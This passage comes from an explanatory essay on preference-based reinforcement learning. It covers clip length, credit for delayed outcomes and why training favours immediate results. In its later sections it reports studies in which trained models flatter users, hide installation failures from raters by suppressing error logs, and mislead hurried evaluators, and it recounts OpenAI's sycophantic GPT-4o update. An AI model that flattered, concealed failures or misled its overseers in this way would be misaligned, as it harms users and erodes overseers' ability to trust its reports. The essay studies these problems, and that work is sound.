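Another experiment compared SP3O with three methods that use whole trajectories, on tasks of increasing length. On HalfCheetah, a simulated robot, reward per step stayed constant for SP3O and one rival as the task got longer, but fell for the other two. On Swimmer, SP3O improved and all three rivals got worse. On the four-legged Ant, SP3O and one rival improved. On the longest tasks, SP3O with at least one of its three clip lengths beat every rival on all three robots. One reason may be that a single answer about a long trajectory contains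 very little information about any particular action in it.

Training GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to produce less toxic text gave a similar result. SP3O compared sentences, while the other methods compared whole passages. When the passages grew from 64 to 256 tokens (word fragments), SP3O reached low toxicity sooner and the other methods took longer. However, toxicity is usually visible in the sentence itself, so the toxicity classifier that rated the text did not have to predict what came later.

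The raters in the robot tests were also simulated. As their estimate of future value, they used the reward the agent went on to collect in the same run, which no human rater would know. Adding this to the reward inside the clip gives the discounted return from the clip's first step onward, whatever the clip's length. The simulated rater in effect compared everything that followed the start of each clip, apart from an adjustment when one clip was closer to the end of its run. Its estimates could differ from the true expected value only through chance in that run, and such differences tend to average out.

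The HalfCheetah result is therefore consistent with the bound, but it is weak evidence about raters who all misjudge the future in the same way. The results for longer tasks have the same limitation, since they show that clips can work better than whole trajectories when the rater judges the future almost perfectly.

The tests also used far more answers than people could give. In the main experiment, at 1,000 steps per run, the simulated raters judged 90,000 steps of footage in each round, or 2,250 pairs of 20-step clips. Each pair got 50 answers and training took 100 rounds, for a total of more than 11 million answers, compared with 700 for the robots of 2017. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest using AI raters or a learned model of preferences.

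### A horizon of one month

Suppose an agent's actions matter for weeks, with steps of one second and an effective horizon of 30 days, or 2,592,000 steps. The discount factor is then 1 − 1/2,592,000. Under the bound, a 2-second clip multiplies the forecasting error by this factor once, leaving 99.99996% of the error.

To halve the error, γ to the power L − 1 has to equal one half. This gives

$$L - 1 \approx 2{,}592{,}000 \times \ln 2 \approx 1{,}797{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

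or about 21 days.

Next, suppose the sampling error should be at most 10% of the maximum return, with 95% confidence. The maximum return cancels out, and the condition becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 40}{N}} = 0.1, \quad \text{so} \quad N \approx 369\,L$$

The footage has to be 369 times as long as one clip, which for 21-day clips comes to about 21 years.

| Clip length | Forecasting error left | Footage needed per round |
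|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 99.99996% | 12 minutes |
| 1 day | 97% | 1 year |
| 1 week | 79% | 7 years |
| 21 days | 50% | 21 years |
| 69 days | 10% | 70 years |

Every row uses about 184 comparisons, and only the length of the clips changes. Using one-day steps instead of one-second steps would give nearly the same results for the longer clips. N is the amount of footage for one round of training, so an agent that needed 100 rounds would need 100 times as much. For the farm agent, whose effective horizon is 1,000 days, halving the forecasting error takes clips of almost two years and about 700 years of footage per round.

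These amounts of footage are sufficient, but less may be enough, because the actual error may be much smaller than the formula's upper bound. Hoeffding's inequality allows for clips whose scores range from zero to the maximum return. If the scores cover only a third of that range, the same guarantee takes a ninth of the footage, or a little over two years with 21-day clips. The forecasting term also assumes the worst case, in which all the raters' mistakes are in the same direction. Independent mistakes would partly cancel. Raters who forecast well may have so little error that it doesn't need to be halved. Viewing could also take less time than the footage covers, since a rater could watch 21 days in fast motion.

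For the same reason, the bound does not prove that short clips fail. If a rater's guess can be wrong by as much as the maximum return, then with less than about nine months of footage per round, no clip length brings the bound's total below that maximum. The error can never exceed the maximum anyway, so in that case the bound guarantees nothing.

### Feedback on every part of an episode

Another line of theory seems to favor short clips. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) study an agent that repeats a task of fixed length, called an episode. They divide each episode into equal segments, give the agent feedback at the end of each one, and ask how the number of segments affects the total return the agent loses while learning.

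The answer depends on the kind of feedback. With yes-or-no feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, more segments speed up learning enormously. If an episode has H steps, m segments and a maximum reward of r_max per step, the loss grows with the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

Du and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of almost this size. In their experiments, H was 100 and the maximum reward was 0.5. With one segment the factor is about 72 billion, and with 20 segments it is about 3.5.

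The probability of a thumbs-up is a logistic function of the total reward in the segment, so it flattens out near 100% when the total is high. Suppose one policy earns 50 over the episode and another earns 40. If the agent gets only one verdict per episode, both policies receive a thumbs-up practically every time, and the agent cannot tell which is better. If the episode is split into 20 segments, the policies earn 2.5 and 2.0 per segment, and the probabilities are 92% and 88%. That difference is small, but the agent can detect it with enough verdicts.

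If the feedback is instead a noisy sum of the rewards in the segment, the number of segments hardly matters. More segments give more scores, but each score covers less of the episode, and the two effects cancel when the aim is to estimate the total for the whole episode. Experiments with both kinds of feedback matched the theory.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended these results to tasks with very large numbers of states and found the same contrast. They also let the segments differ in length. With yes-or-no feedback, each segment adds a penalty that grows exponentially with its length, so a few long segments can account for most of the total penalty. For a given number of segments, equal lengths gave the best guarantee and the best results in their experiments. They leave open whether a better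 algorithm could benefit from unequal lengths.

These results apply less directly to comparisons. When a rater compares two clips, the probability of preferring one depends on the difference between their totals, so the choice between two long, excellent clips can still be uncertain. The probability flattens out only when one clip is far better than the other, as when one shows a good harvest and the other a failed one.

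More basically, the theory does not show that two-second clips are enough because its raters never have to forecast anything. In both papers, their feedback depends on the true total reward in the segment, with some randomness. The agent also receives feedback on every segment, including the one in which a late reward arrives, whereas the raters in 2017 saw only a small sample of what their agents did.

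Real raters have to judge the reward from what they see. When the reward is visible, as when a game character shoots an enemy, a short clip may be enough. But a two-second video of a patient swallowing a pill does not show whether the medicine will work. A rater could judge every two-second clip from a year of treatment without ever seeing whether the patient's health had improved.

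## How credit for a late outcome reaches the act that caused it

A rater cannot tell from two seconds of video whether a patient's pill will work. As with the farm's failed harvest, though, it may be enough if raters recognize good health and the agent learns which treatment led to it. The agent learns the value of each state from the rewards that tend to follow it, so states that usually lead to recovery gain value, and the agent learns to prefer actions that lead to those states.

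This argument depends on four conditions, each of which can fail. Rewards have to add up over time, the outcome has to appear in what raters see, raters have to recognize it, and it has to come within the agent's horizon.

Suppose the farm agent promises a neighbor in spring not to pump from their shared well in August, and the neighbor lends it a harvester in return. In August it pumps anyway and the crop does well. A clip of the promise shows a sensible deal, and a clip from August shows a well-watered field. To the farm's owner, a kept promise is worth 5, pumping without having promised anything is also worth 5, doing neither is worth 0, and a broken promise is worth −20. To match the first three values, a reward that scores each moment separately and adds the scores has to give the promise 5 and the pumping 5. The broken promise then gets 10, the highest total of the four cases. The sum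 can be right only if the August observation includes the promise, for example in a log that the rater also sees. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), a paper on delayed rewards, has a similar requirement for tasks whose only reward comes at the end. The last state has to contain a record of what earlier actions contributed.

The second condition fails when fertilizer seeps into the neighbor's drinking water, where the farm has no camera or sensor. No clip shows the damage, so raters comparing clips can't penalize it. The third fails when a rater sees the outcome but misjudges it. A field that yields 6 tons of maize looks like a success to someone who doesn't know it used to yield 8.

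The fourth condition can be checked with arithmetic. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one-second steps, an outcome ten minutes (600 steps) away keeps 0.99^600, or about 0.2%, of its weight. An outcome an hour away keeps about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of its weight. For a harvest two years away to keep half its weight, the discount factor would have to be about 0.999999989 per second. A designer can set the discount factor that high, but the agent then has to learn from returns that include everything else that happens in those two years.

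Even when all four conditions hold, the learner has to solve two credit problems. Raters judge whole clips, so the reward model has to divide each judgment among the steps of the clip. The agent then has to connect rewards with actions it took long before.

### Which steps of a clip earned the rater's choice

The standard formula gives every step in the preferred clip equal credit, which can make a bad gamble look good if it happened to succeed. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a small example. An agent can gamble, which leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time, or choose a safe action that always leads to a neutral state worth 0. The safe action is better on average. The raters' data consist of four comparisons. A winning gamble beats the safe choice in two of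 them and a losing gamble in the third, and the safe choice beats a losing gamble in the fourth.

If all scores start at zero, the reward model gives each clip in a comparison a 50% chance of being preferred. Each answer then raises the score of every step in the preferred clip by 0.5 and lowers the score of every step in the other clip by 0.5. The act of gambling gains 0.5 from each of the two wins over the safe action. It gains and loses 0.5 in the comparison between two gambles, and loses 0.5 in the last comparison, where the safe action is preferred. Gambling ends up at +0.5 and the safe action at −0.5. Every answer was correct, but wins are much more common in these comparisons than in real gambles, and the act of gambling gets part of the credit for them.

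More training on the same four answers does not reliably fix this. If the reward model adds 3 to the score for gambling and subtracts 3 from the scores of both the good and the bad state, every clip total stays the same, so both versions fit the comparisons equally well. Gao and colleagues trained the standard model 500 times from different random starting points. It predicted all the raters' answers correctly every time, yet in almost half the runs it scored the gamble above the safe action.

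Their correction is to let the score of an action depend on what came next. The model learns one score for gambling when a win follows and another for gambling when a loss follows. To get a single reward for the action, it averages over the futures that are likely after it:

$$r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future} \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[r(s,a \mid \text{future})\right]$$

If gambling scores 2 before a win and −1 before a loss, its average score is 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7, which is below the safe action's 0. The probabilities come from a large set of unrated recorded behavior, where gambles lose at their true rate. With this correction, the safe action consistently scored higher in the same 500-run test.

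The agent may still behave well even if the error is not corrected. The comparisons show that a gamble plus a win beats the safe choice, which beats a gamble plus a loss. If the gamble loses nine times out of ten, an agent that adds up the rewards from both steps will still make the safe choice, unless the reward model scores the win more than nine times as far above the safe choice as it scores the loss below it. Gao and colleagues accept that ordinary reinforcement learning may recover the best policy. But the agent has to experience enough losses to undo the mistake, which is easy when a loss comes one step later and hard when it comes after two years.

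When human raters watched three-second clips, the correction helped in most cases. On a task where a simulated hand had to turn a pen, it raised the score from 14 to 71, compared with 79 for an agent trained on the true reward. On one set of walking data, it did slightly worse than the standard model. The model's lookahead was usually only five steps, and a much longer lookahead made the results less stable. The method therefore corrects for luck that shows within the clip, but the rater has to foresee a gamble's loss if it comes after the last frame.

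Another approach is to guess which moments the rater paid attention to. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, train a world model, a network that predicts what happens next from what has happened so far. Its attention mechanism gives each past step a weight in the prediction. They treat these weights as a measure of importance and push the reward model to divide a clip's predicted return in the same proportions. With simulated raters, this recovered 20% more reward on average on MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks, and 15% more on the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies learn to move. The average success rate on MetaWorld was 0.66, compared with 0.56 for PEBBLE, the method they built on, and the average normalized return on the Control Suite was 0.59, compared with PEBBLE's 0.48.

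Dividing the return evenly among the steps did only about as well as PEBBLE, so the attention weights seem to matter. But Verma and Metcalf point out that the world model may not give the most weight to the moments people care about. This mismatch is more likely when a cause acts slowly. For example, soil condition contributes almost nothing to a prediction of tomorrow's camera image, so a model trained on such predictions could give it very little weight.

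A method can also avoid dividing the verdict. In *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns by imitating recorded clips, and every action in a clip gets the same weight, which grows with the estimated advantage of the whole clip. After 500 comparisons by a simulated rater, the success rate across ten robot-arm tasks was 78%. When the researchers used the same learned function to weight each step separately, success fell to between 63% and 67%, depending on the type of network. Ten human raters also made 50 comparisons each on two of the tasks. PAWS reached 86% on opening a door, compared with 77% for its best rival, but its lead on pressing a button was only 2 percentage points.

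These experiments show the drawback that Knox and colleagues expected from longer clips. With roughly the same amount of footage, step-by-step training got much worse as clips grew from one step to about 16, because each verdict covered more steps. Training on whole clips held up better, but the recorded behavior suited it because each clip came from a single policy that was good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect their method to do less well when a clip mixes good and bad actions, as two years of footage from a farm nearly always would.

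Raters can also explain their choices. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road vehicle, tagged with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A reward model that also learned to predict the tags raised the vehicle's success rate from 67% to 73%. In blind comparisons, three people preferred its behavior 65% of the time, compared with 33% for the model without tags. But the researchers got similar improvements without any tags by penalizing rewards that were large or changed abruptly from step to step. That version succeeded 75% of the time and was preferred in 68% of the blind comparisons. The tags also describe whole clips rather than particular moments.

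### How a late reward travels backward

Now suppose the reward model is perfect, so that a failed harvest gets the right penalty on the day it happens. The usual way to carry the penalty back to earlier states is temporal-difference learning. After every step, the agent compares the value it had assigned to the state it just left with a better-informed estimate, which is the reward it received plus the value of the state it reached. It then moves the old value part of the way toward the new estimate:

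$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\left[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

The learning rate η determines how far the value moves. For example, suppose a chain of three states (a bare field, thin soil and weak seedlings) leads to a failed harvest with a reward of −10. All values start at 0, η is 0.5, and there is no discounting.

| Pass through the chain | Bare field | Thin soil | Weak seedlings |
|---|---|---|---|
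| 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | 0 | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −1.25 | −5 | −8.75 |
| 4 | −3.1 | −6.9 | −9.4 |

On the first pass, the agent learns only that weak seedlings are bad. On the second it learns that thin soil leads to something bad, and the bare field's value does not change until the third. Each pass carries the penalty's effect back one state. If every day had its own separate value, a penalty two years later would need 730 passes to reach the day of the decision. At two years per pass, that is 1,460 years of farming. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, in the setting they analyze, the number of updates needed to correct a wrong initial value grows exponentially with the delay.

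The agent can learn sooner if it observes something that connects the cause with the effect. Suppose the farm tests its soil every spring. The agent can learn within months that a bare winter lowers the reading, and it can learn separately, from any field, that low readings come before poor harvests, so neither lesson takes two years. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) applies the same idea to a program that encourages people to keep exercising. In its causal model, earlier actions affect later weeks through two weekly quantities, so the system can learn the value of those quantities directly. It can also divide each week's reward among that week's 12 decisions according to what it observed after each one. This approach requires knowing which quantities carry the effect and being able to measure them.

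Eligibility traces carry credit back faster without such knowledge. The agent marks every state it visits with a trace that fades at each step, and when something unexpected happens, it updates all the marked states in proportion to their remaining traces. If a trace keeps 90% of its strength per step, the failed harvest changes all three values in the example on the first pass, to −5, −4.5 and −4.05. But after 44 steps, only 1% of a trace remains. To keep half its strength for two years, a trace would have to fade by only about 0.1% a day, and the harvest would then change the value of nearly every state the agent had visited in the meantime.

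Discounting also assigns the most blame to whatever happened last. *Hindsight-DICE* (Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam, 2023) gives the example of an agent that walks through fire three times, picks up a diamond and then receives one large negative reward for the whole trip. With discounting, a typical algorithm discourages picking up the diamond more strongly than walking into the fire.

### Noise between the act and the outcome

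An agent that waits for the final return and credits it to every earlier act doesn't have to pass credit back slowly from one state to the next. But the return also reflects everything else that affected it, such as the weather, grain prices and a broken tractor. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) shows that when the rewards between the act and the outcome vary a lot, the signal-to-noise ratio of the learning signal falls in inverse proportion to their variance. Discounting reduces this noise by leaving out most of the future, including the late outcome.

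They demonstrated this with simple video games. In one, the agent can pick up a key, then spends 30 seconds collecting apples for points, and finally reaches a door that opens only with the key. When the points from apples hardly varied, even a fairly simple agent without discounting learned to take the key. As the points varied more, it performed worse, although the delay was the same.

Their solution, Temporal Value Transport, uses the agent's memory. An agent at the door has to predict how much reward is coming, and this depends on whether it has the key, so it learns to recall the moment when it picked up the key. Whenever the agent strongly recalls a past moment, the algorithm adds the value it predicts now to the reward of that moment. Call the moment at the key k and the moment at the door d. If the agent recalls k at d, the return G it uses for learning about k becomes

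$$G_k = r_k + \gamma V_{k+1} + \alpha V_d$$

The last term leaves out the apples, and α discounts the whole jump by the same amount regardless of its length. The agent learned to fetch the key, which the comparison agents failed to do reliably. In another game, it had to find a colored square in a maze and pick the matching color after the apples. It was again the only agent to succeed when the apples were worth many points, and it also learned with a delay of 60 seconds. Recalling an irrelevant moment can send credit to the wrong place, and on one ordinary task the agent did slightly worse with the algorithm than without it. Hung and colleagues also acknowledge that learning is slow. The agent must first pick up the key by accident, in a small share of many attempts, before it has anything useful to recall.

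RUDDER moves reward to the steps where the predicted return changes. A network reads the whole trajectory and predicts the final return at every step, and the agent receives any change in the prediction as its reward at that step. On the farm, skipping the cover crop saves 3,000 dollars but will lose 20,000, so the prediction for the next two years might fall from 100,000 to 83,000 dollars on the day the agent skips it. The agent gets the 17,000-dollar penalty that same day. When the poor harvest comes, the prediction doesn't change, so there is no further penalty. The rewards still add up to the same return, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same.

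In one test, the agent received small rewards for running away from a bomb, but earned more on average by first going to defuse it, which was rewarded only at the end and only half the time. RUDDER learned this faster than the older methods at every delay tested, and its lead grew roughly exponentially with the delay. The gains on Atari games were more modest. Adding RUDDER to a standard algorithm sped up learning on 32 of 52 games and raised the final score on 29. The network has trouble with very long sequences, and a wrong prediction creates a false reward. It also has to learn from completed trajectories, so the farm's network could predict the loss from a bare field only after seeing many poor harvests.

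*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later variants of return decomposition. The simplest spreads the final return evenly over all steps, which requires no prediction. However, *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) notes that passing a final reward back to every step can reinforce useless actions in successful attempts and suppress useful ones in failed attempts.

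Another method asks how much more likely an action looks once the outcome is known. If π is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and h is the probability that it took this action given that the return turned out to be Z, then

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, Z)}\right) Z\right]$$

Suppose the agent skips the cover crop in half of all years, but in 90% of the years that led to a loss of 20. Skipping then gets 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 44%, of the blame for such a loss. If the agent also paints the barn in half of all years, and in half of the years that led to that loss, painting gets none. Velu and colleagues found that the ratio of the two probabilities is unstable when a network estimates it directly, and they developed a more stable way to estimate it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adapts the approach to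 agents built on language models.

### Letting a language model find the cause

Assigning credit for late outcomes has become a central problem for such agents, which may take many actions before anyone can tell whether they succeeded. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the subject, calls it a bottleneck that gets worse as trajectories become more complex. Language models also offer a new solution, because they have learned a lot about what causes what. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent writes summaries of its work that cite the turns it considers critical. Training then compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts at the same task, and assigns a larger share of the final reward to the turns whose importance the comparison supports.

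*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) uses a separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a similar job. The model reads the record of what happened, identifies the earlier events that explain each outcome and gives each event a weight. A simple program then moves the reward to those events in proportion to their weights, without changing the total. The program can repeat this step, moving the penalty for a failed harvest to the thin soil that caused it, then to the bare field that caused the thin soil. The explanations do not depend on the reward, so they still apply if raters later change their minds about what is good.

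They tested the method on Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, and gave the whole reward for technology at the end. The ordinary algorithm barely did better than random play. LaRe, a rival method that uses a language model to help construct a substitute reward, scored almost as high as the new method when games lasted up to 150 steps, but only about half as high when they lasted up to 1,000.

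This is good evidence that prior knowledge can replace much trial and error, at least in a game whose rules resemble common sense. A language model trained on text about agriculture would probably link a poor harvest to bare soil after a single example. It would help less with a cause that nobody has written about, and a plausible but wrong explanation would assign the reward to the wrong act.

### An agent that lives only once

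Most of these methods learned from many repetitions of the same delay. The games restart, so the agent can meet the same door thousands of times. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that an agent with one uninterrupted life can't collect many trajectories from the same starting conditions, and that the consequences of its actions persist and may be irreversible. They list assigning credit over long delays among ten properties that such an agent should have, and know of no published evaluation in which a single agent has shown all ten.

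On the farm, the shortage of repetitions is severe. Suppose weather and prices make the harvest income vary with a standard deviation of 60,000 dollars, and the agent wants to detect the loss of 20,000 from skipping the cover crop. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the agent needs n years of each choice, where

$$20{,}000 = 2 \times 60{,}000 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \quad \text{so} \quad n = 72$$

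With one decision each autumn, that takes 144 years, plus two more for the last harvest. Replaying stored memories would help the agent learn more from each year, but it would not add new harvests.

An agent with many fields could do much better by sowing the cover crop on half of them. It would get its comparisons all at once, and because neighboring fields have the same weather and prices, much of the noise would cancel. Copies of an agent on many farms could also pool their experience. But the farm has only one well, and if years of pumping let salt water into it, the agent sees that outcome only once, too late to use what it learns. To avoid such a mistake, it has to know about the danger beforehand, from what others have learned or from a simulation.

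## Why the method favors results that show at once

A late outcome loses influence on training when the rater doesn't foresee it, when no clip shows it, or when the agent's horizon is too short. This happens to good and bad outcomes alike, while effects that appear within a second or two keep their full weight. Training therefore favors acts with immediate benefits. How strongly it favors them depends on how much of each late effect is lost and on how hard training searches for acts that score better because of the loss.

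### A discount nobody chose

Let w be the share of a late effect's value that influences training by any route. That value already includes any discounting the farm's owner wants, so a w below 1 is an error. If one act is worth 1 now and another is worth 3 later, the later one counts for only 3w in training, so training favors the first act whenever w is below one third.

In the farm example, the bare field ranks above the cover crop when w is below 0.31. That value of w corresponds to the earlier threshold, an expected loss of 6,200 dollars instead of the true 20,000.

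If all effects came equally late, a low w would not change which act ranks higher, because 3w is still more than 2w. The ranking goes wrong only when early effects are compared with late ones.

As a result, training can reward an act whose later harm outweighs its immediate benefit. Suppose an act gains 1 now and loses 3 later, as pumping too much water from the well might. Its true value is −2, but with w = 0.2 training scores it at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Training can also penalize an act whose benefits come later. An act that loses 1 now and gains 3 later is worth 2, but training scores it at −0.4. Maintenance, learning and preparation are acts of this kind. The farm agent might overhaul the harvester in winter, try a new wheat variety on one field, or store fodder in case of drought. A short clip of any of these shows the time and money spent but no benefit.

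Many decisions fit both descriptions, depending on what someone considers normal. If healthy soil is normal, skipping the cover crop is a hidden cost; if poor soil is normal, sowing it is an unrewarded investment. But missing investments are harder to notice. Raters may eventually see the damage from too much pumping, but no clip can show the results of a trial plot that the agent never planted.

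### How training finds the raters' mistakes

Raters also overrate some acts and underrate others. These errors would cancel out on average if the agent picked its acts at random. But training favors the acts with the highest scores, and an act can score high because it is good or because raters overrate it.

If 1,000 options are equally good and the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution, the best-looking option is overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. With 10 options the figure is 1.5, and with a million it is 4.9. If the standard deviation of the errors is 2,000 dollars, the winner among 1,000 looks about 6,500 dollars better than it is. Searching still helps when the options really differ. If their true values vary as much as the errors do, about half of the winner's lead over the average option is real.

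The search is more dangerous when late effects work against early ones. Suppose raters see only the immediate gain, and each dollar gained now costs c dollars later on average. The winner among 1,000 options gains 3.2 standard deviations now and loses 3.2c later. A wider search makes the farm worse off if c is above 1 and better off if c is below 1, though by less than the scores indicate. If early and late effects are unrelated, the search leaves the late ones to chance.

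Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training magnifies a bias in the reward of a language model. They analyze a common form of training that rewards high scores but penalizes the model for moving far from its original behavior. A setting β controls how strongly the reward counts. For any behavior g, which is 1 when it occurs and 0 when it does not, training changes its frequency by

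$$\frac{\text{Cov}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}$$

Here r is the reward, and the covariance and the average refer to the model before training. The behavior becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^{βr}.

The same formula applies to the farm. The earlier rater who expected a loss of 5,000 dollars preferred the bare field 65% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.6. With a larger β, training turns this mild preference into a nearly fixed habit. If the agent starts out skipping the cover crop in half of all years, then after training it skips 65% of the time with β = 1, 95% with β = 5 and 99.8% with β = 10.

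Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user states a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a language model generate several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, agreement with the user rose on these questions and fell on the others.

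They also derive a correction that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop agreement from increasing. It requires reliably detecting agreement during training. A similar correction for delayed harm would require detecting the harm before it happens.

Collecting new comparisons during training can catch many overrated behaviors. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless volleys. New comparisons can correct this because raters can see the volleys in the clips. But a rater who sees a neat autumn field will probably make the same mistake the hundredth time as the first, because the clip doesn't show what happens later.

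### Raters who see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, offer a more general theory of incomplete evidence. In their model, the rater sees only some of what the agent does, forms a belief about the rest and prefers the record with the higher expected return under that belief. Training then maximizes how good the agent's behavior looks to the rater. If G is the true return of a trajectory and G_obs is the return the rater expects after seeing their part of it, the two possible errors are

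$$E^{+} = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^{-} = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

E⁺ measures overestimation, as with a hidden late cost, and E⁻ measures underestimation, as with an investment whose benefits the rater does not see.

In two examples, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. In the first, the agent can suppress error messages, so an empty log may mean that the installation failed or that the agent never tried it. If raters are not suspicious enough, the agent learns to hide its failures. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long report, which the rater would rather not read. If the rater doubts that an empty log means success, the agent learns to produce the report anyway. If the rater is too trusting, the agent learns to skip the installation, because an empty log already looks like success.

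That last case resembles a maintenance problem. A serviced harvester and an unserviced one look the same for months, so a trusting rater gives both the same score, and skipping the service is cheaper.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy scores better by increasing the rater's overestimation, and overjustification when a policy reduces underestimation but lowers the true return. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if training favors a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the favored policy must show at least one of these faults compared with the optimal one. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

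A clip that stops before the outcome can be treated as a longer record whose later part is hidden, so the theory applies even though it is not specifically about delay. In the worst case, no clip shows the outcome. Even then, a rater who knew the agent's exact policy and how the world works could judge correctly.

Lang and colleagues also told the learning algorithm what the rater believed about the hidden events. Ordinary training had failed in all four of their small test cases, but with this information the agent found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the rater's choices did not contain enough information to distinguish success with the error messages left on from success with them turned off. The researchers knew the simulated rater's beliefs exactly, which would be hard with a person judging the future of a farm.

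### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its underlying model, GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as trying to please users by validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

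The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favor agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

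People can press thumbs-up as soon as they have read an answer, before they quit the job or send the angry message it encouraged. The checks before release had a similar weakness. A small group of users tried the new model, and their ratings and usage looked good, so the company launched it even though some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off.

OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users is good evidence that immediate approval can mislead a developer, but it does not isolate the effect of delay. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. Part of the problem was also that people liked the flattery, some of which was obvious at once.

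In a controlled comparison of AI assistants before and after training on human feedback, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found higher ratings and worse answers. After training, more than 80% of responses got the top rating from evaluators, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements).

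Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, studied whether people change their minds about a chatbot's answer after acting on it. Their browser extension asked for a rating after a conversation and again when it detected a related event, such as a confirmation email for a trip. Eight people used it for two weeks, producing 182 conversations and 71 follow-up ratings. When people's trust in an answer changed, it usually fell, and they attributed the change to checking other sources or looking at their options again. The decline was barely significant (p = 0.045), and some of it could come from selection, because people may be more likely to act on answers they have overrated. The shopping-advice experiment in the next section more directly tests the effect of seeing outcomes.

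### A disputed experiment with hurried raters

An experiment with real raters seemed to show that training on human approval teaches models to hide their errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then gave people 3 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, or 10 minutes for a program. The 35 people who judged answers were experienced readers, and the 10 who judged programs were students who knew the programming language.

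After training, raters approved of the answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often, depending on the reward model, and of the programs 14 points more often, but correctness barely improved. Raters also accepted more of the wrong results. The share they accepted rose from 41% to 65% for answers in one of the two question-answering setups, and from 30% to 48% for programs. The reward for programs depended on passing two simple tests, because people with little time tend to check programs that way. The trained model's incorrect programs often passed every test the raters wrote and were harder to read.

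Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. It had cut the stories so short during training that in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward arguments for sounding right but could not check them. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness.

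Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. The original numbers are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

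The repeat experiment also provides evidence about missing information. When the shortened stories were used again and the other changes were kept, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the model still did not gain reward at the expense of correctness. The model learned to answer correctly only when both it and the reward model had the full story. Since both got the full story at the same time, the result does not show how much of the improvement came from better judging.

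### How people judge long episodes

Showing raters a longer clip that includes the late outcome may not fully solve the problem. The 2017 formula assumes that raters add up the good and bad moments in a clip, but psychologists have found that people judging a past experience do something closer to averaging a few of its moments.

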